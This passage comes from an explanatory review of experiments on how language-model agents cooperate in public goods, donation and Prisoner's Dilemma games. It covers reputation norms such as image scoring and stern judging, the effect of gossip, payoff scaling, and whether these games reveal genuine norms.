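| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When the prompt stated the goal, three models contributed almost nothing at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly distinguished a small risk from a large one. A player who strongly dislikes risk might contribute 20 units even at a 10% risk. But under the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually identified the plan with the higher average payoff when asked separately, yet still contributed almost the same at low and high risk. They seem to have followed a rule of contributing an equal share regardless of the risk.

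Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five programs that followed fixed rules. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour affected contributions much more than the level of risk did, but the models' responses were not always reciprocal. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 8.5 units when nobody else contributed and only 4.5 when the others always gave the maximum. Giving less to generous partners makes sense because they reach the target without help, but it is the opposite of reciprocity. Qwen3-235B gave about 30 units to partners who never contributed, including 12 after the group could no longer reach the target.

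In mixed groups, Qwen3-235B caused a different problem, because it usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If five Gemini players contribute 20 units each and one Qwen player contributes 18, the pool reaches 118, which is 2 units short of the target. Such groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, while all-Gemini groups never failed. None of the Gemini players made up the difference, since they had no sign in the earlier rounds that they would need to.

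### How observers judge a refusal to help

In larger populations, people often meet strangers whom they know only by reputation. Indirect reciprocity therefore needs a rule for assigning reputations based on how people treat others. The choice of rule matters most when someone refuses to help a person who has behaved badly.

Suppose Eve has a bad reputation because she refused to help Carl, who is in good standing. Ann then refuses to help Eve. Under image scoring, the simplest rule, observers approve of every act of help and disapprove of every refusal, so Ann's reputation suffers as Eve's did. Under a second-order norm, observers also consider the reputation of the person who needs help. The table compares image scoring with one such norm, called stern judging.

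| What Ann does | Image scoring | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps Carl** | Good | Good |
| **Refuses to help Carl** | Bad | Bad |
| **Helps Eve** | Good | Bad |
| **Refuses to help Eve** | Bad | Good |

Under image scoring, Ann has a reason to help Eve even if Eve refuses to help others, because others may refuse to help Ann if she doesn't. Eve can then keep refusing people without losing much. Under stern judging, Ann can punish Eve by refusing to help her and still keep her own good reputation. Third-order norms also take Ann's own reputation into account.

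Reputation can make helping worthwhile even for selfish players. In the version of the donation game that Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse, a donor pays c to give someone else b, where b is greater than c. The donor is the recipient in the next round, with a new partner, and no pair meets twice. Let γ be the value today of a point earned in the next round. Suppose that nobody ever again helps a player who has refused someone in good standing. Helping costs c now and earns b in the next round, so it pays if

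γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b.

If helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 3, γ must be at least one third. The argument also holds only if the game has no known final round. Otherwise the last donor has no reason to help, which removes the previous donor's reason, and so on back to the start.

### Reputation without a verdict

An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, described by Anagnou and Salge, provides some of the best-known evidence on indirect reciprocity among models. Twelve copies of a model decided over twelve rounds how much to give each other, each following a one-sentence strategy it had written. The six highest-scoring agents then survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, giving rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. Groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents often collapsed.

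When the agents could also spend resources to punish each other, the Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while the Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. All three models date from 2024, and results varied between runs of the same model. Zhu and colleagues point out that each game had a fixed length, so by the argument above, purely selfish agents should not have cooperated. The Claude agents' cooperation may therefore reflect a habit from training more than an understanding of the incentives.

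Tewolde and colleagues compared direct and indirect reciprocity in newer models, using the same four social dilemmas as before. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, which was high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The table shows average results on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Conditions | Average result |
|---|---|
| **One round only** | 0.07 |
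| **Same partner every round** | 0.59 |
| **New partners, with their past actions shown** | 0.32 |
| **New partners, with their earlier partners' past actions shown too** | 0.23 |

Reputation was much less effective than repeated play with the same partner. In contrast, an experiment suggests that people may give more in indirect than in direct reciprocity. The last row adds the history a player would need to apply a second-order norm, since it can show whether a partner's refusal was justified. This history did not help the models, although the drop from 0.32 to 0.23 is well within the margin of error.

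Neither norm explains how the models often treated strangers. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. They also defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. Gemini and Claude sometimes mentioned reciprocity in their written reasoning when they played the same partner repeatedly, but no model mentioned it when partners changed.

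### Gossip

Zhu and colleagues got much better results by letting agents talk about each other. After each interaction, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from approving to critical. Later donors could read these messages before deciding whether to help. The researchers instructed each agent to pursue its own long-term interest, and tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 in a game without a fixed end.

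| Model | Donors who helped, without gossip | Donors who helped, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning** | 0% | 100% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 36% | 99% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning** | 0% | 94% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% |
| **Kimi K2** | 0% | 73% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% |

The agents also gradually stopped helping a silent agent that always defected. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than these two, partly because they could check the gossip against their own experience.

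Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives, rather than being less cooperative by nature. In games with a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even when there was gossip, while some conventional models kept helping. Reasoning models also became more cooperative as future rewards became more valuable. This would explain why they free-ride in a public goods game that offers no later reward. But the table gives only modest support for a difference between the two kinds of model. DeepSeek-V3.1, the only model tested both with and without reasoning, never helped without gossip and nearly always helped with it in both cases.

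Gossip may have worked better than a list of past actions because it included a verdict. A model that read criticism of Eve didn't have to decide whether her refusal was justified. Jung and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They showed models a stranger's public score, with a short history, before a one-round game. Reasoning models' cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and conventional models' rate was 37 points higher.

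Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation fell sharply unless the agents knew that 1 meant good and 0 meant bad. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. The experiments on gossip and on past actions used different models, games and prompts, so a direct comparison would need to add a verdict to Tewolde and colleagues' records and keep everything else the same.

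### One free-rider in a group of three

Judging a refusal is harder in a group, where withholding help from one player also hurts the others. Suppose Ann, Ben and Eve can each put 1 point into a pot that doubles and is then split equally. Ann and Ben are in good standing, and Eve isn't. If only Ann and Ben contribute, they gain 1/3 of a point each and Eve gains 4/3. If nobody contributes, nobody gains anything. Ann and Ben each lose a small gain by holding back, but they also deny Eve a much larger one.

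*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out which norms can sustain cooperation in such groups when players sometimes make mistakes. The most successful norms share the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute if both others are in good standing. If exactly one has a bad reputation, a player in good standing should hold back, and observers should not think less of that player for it.

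The 128 norms that follow this rule differ only in how they treat other cases. When the pot doubled, 656 combinations of a norm and a cooperative strategy could resist small numbers of players using any other strategy. When the pot grew by only a tenth, which makes free-riding more tempting, only the 128 could do so. The rule works because it stops free-riding before it spreads. If players held back only when both of the others had bad reputations, a single free-rider could continue to profit.

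Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, to judge players in a three-player game. They asked about each case 50 times, and they called the two actions X and Y so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the answers. Both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back, whatever the other players' reputations, which is close to the rule known as image scoring.

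Two longer prompts made the models more accepting of punishment. One summarised the best norms for two-player games, and the other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free-riding. The models then approved more often of withholding cooperation when both of the other players had bad reputations, but when only one did, they approved in only a minority of cases. If a community relied on these judgements, Ann would usually damage her own reputation by refusing to subsidise Eve.

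Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to protect cooperation from free-riders. But Tewolde and colleagues cite evidence that simple rules like image scoring describe people's behaviour better than higher-order ones. A model that copied people faithfully might therefore fail this test too, so the result doesn't show that the models have failed to learn human norms. The two models only judged other players' actions, and might act differently when their own points were at stake.

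### Do these games reveal norms?

Language models are trained on many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they may recognise the game and repeat what textbooks say about it. Anagnou and Salge raise the same concern about a prompt that begins "You are participating in a public goods game". Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is common in training data.

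Researchers try to stop models from recognising the games by disguising them. Akata and colleagues called the options J and F and tried different cover stories, but GPT-4 remained unforgiving. When Huynh and colleagues removed the name of their game and the climate story, most models' average contributions hardly changed. These checks show that the results don't depend on particular words, but a model could still recognise the pattern of payoffs. Recognition is a poor explanation for the contributions that Huynh and colleagues saw when there was no risk, because no textbook would recommend contributing in that case. Games like Cleanup, where no action is labelled "contribute", would make recognition harder.

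Even rescaling a game's payoffs, which should make no difference, can affect cooperation. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. Like counting money in cents instead of dollars, this leaves every best response and equilibrium unchanged. Each model played copies of itself in five languages. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales.

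| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 40% | 49% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% |

The largest changes came at the low end of the scale, where the prompt contained decimals, so the format of the numbers may matter as well as their size. People also react to the size of the stakes, but usually only modestly and only when the stakes are large compared with their income.

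Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing models under the same prompt and changing only one thing, such as whether agents can gossip, but even the direction of an effect may depend on the payoff scale. Han and colleagues told some agents "You are cooperative" and others "You are selfish". When no payoff was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if it called them cooperative, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more if it called them selfish. The game's story was about suspects under interrogation, so some models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helpful to the police. That could explain a reversal at every scale, but not one that disappears at larger scales. A result is more convincing if it holds across several payoff scales and wordings, but few of the experiments in this section varied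 both.

Anagnou and Salge mainly object that researchers supply the motive they hope to find. Agents in the generational experiment, for example, were told to finish with as many units as possible, so the payoffs may be enough to explain why they cooperate or punish free-riders. Anagnou and Salge define a norm as a regular way of behaving that members of a group maintain by rewarding or punishing each other, where another group in similar circumstances could have settled on a different one. Members must therefore have something at stake that others can affect. People care about their reputation and about fairness before they enter a laboratory, but we know much less about what, if anything, plays this role in a language model.

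Experiments with people use explicit payoffs too, as Anagnou and Salge acknowledge. The payoffs also can't explain some of the models' behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in the last round, when defecting would have earned more. Several models contributed to the climate pool when there was no risk, and two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, almost stopped once the prompt told them to care only about their own payoff. When the prompt gave no goal, these models apparently followed a habit of contributing a fair share, perhaps learned from human text. But nobody in the game rewarded them for contributing or punished them for not doing so, so this is evidence of a habit but not yet of a norm.

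Some evidence suggests that models also respond to social pressure when no points are at stake. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Bito and colleagues (2026) in which six models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer, after colleagues argued for the other side. Five of the six gave in more often when they had a social reason to, for example because the vote was not secret or they would keep working with the same colleagues. The colleagues were only lines in the prompt and could not react to the vote. Anagnou and Salge propose putting models in groups where they can reward and sanction each other but have no score to maximise, then checking whether different groups settle on different rules. They would measure the agents' actions rather than their statements, because a model may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.
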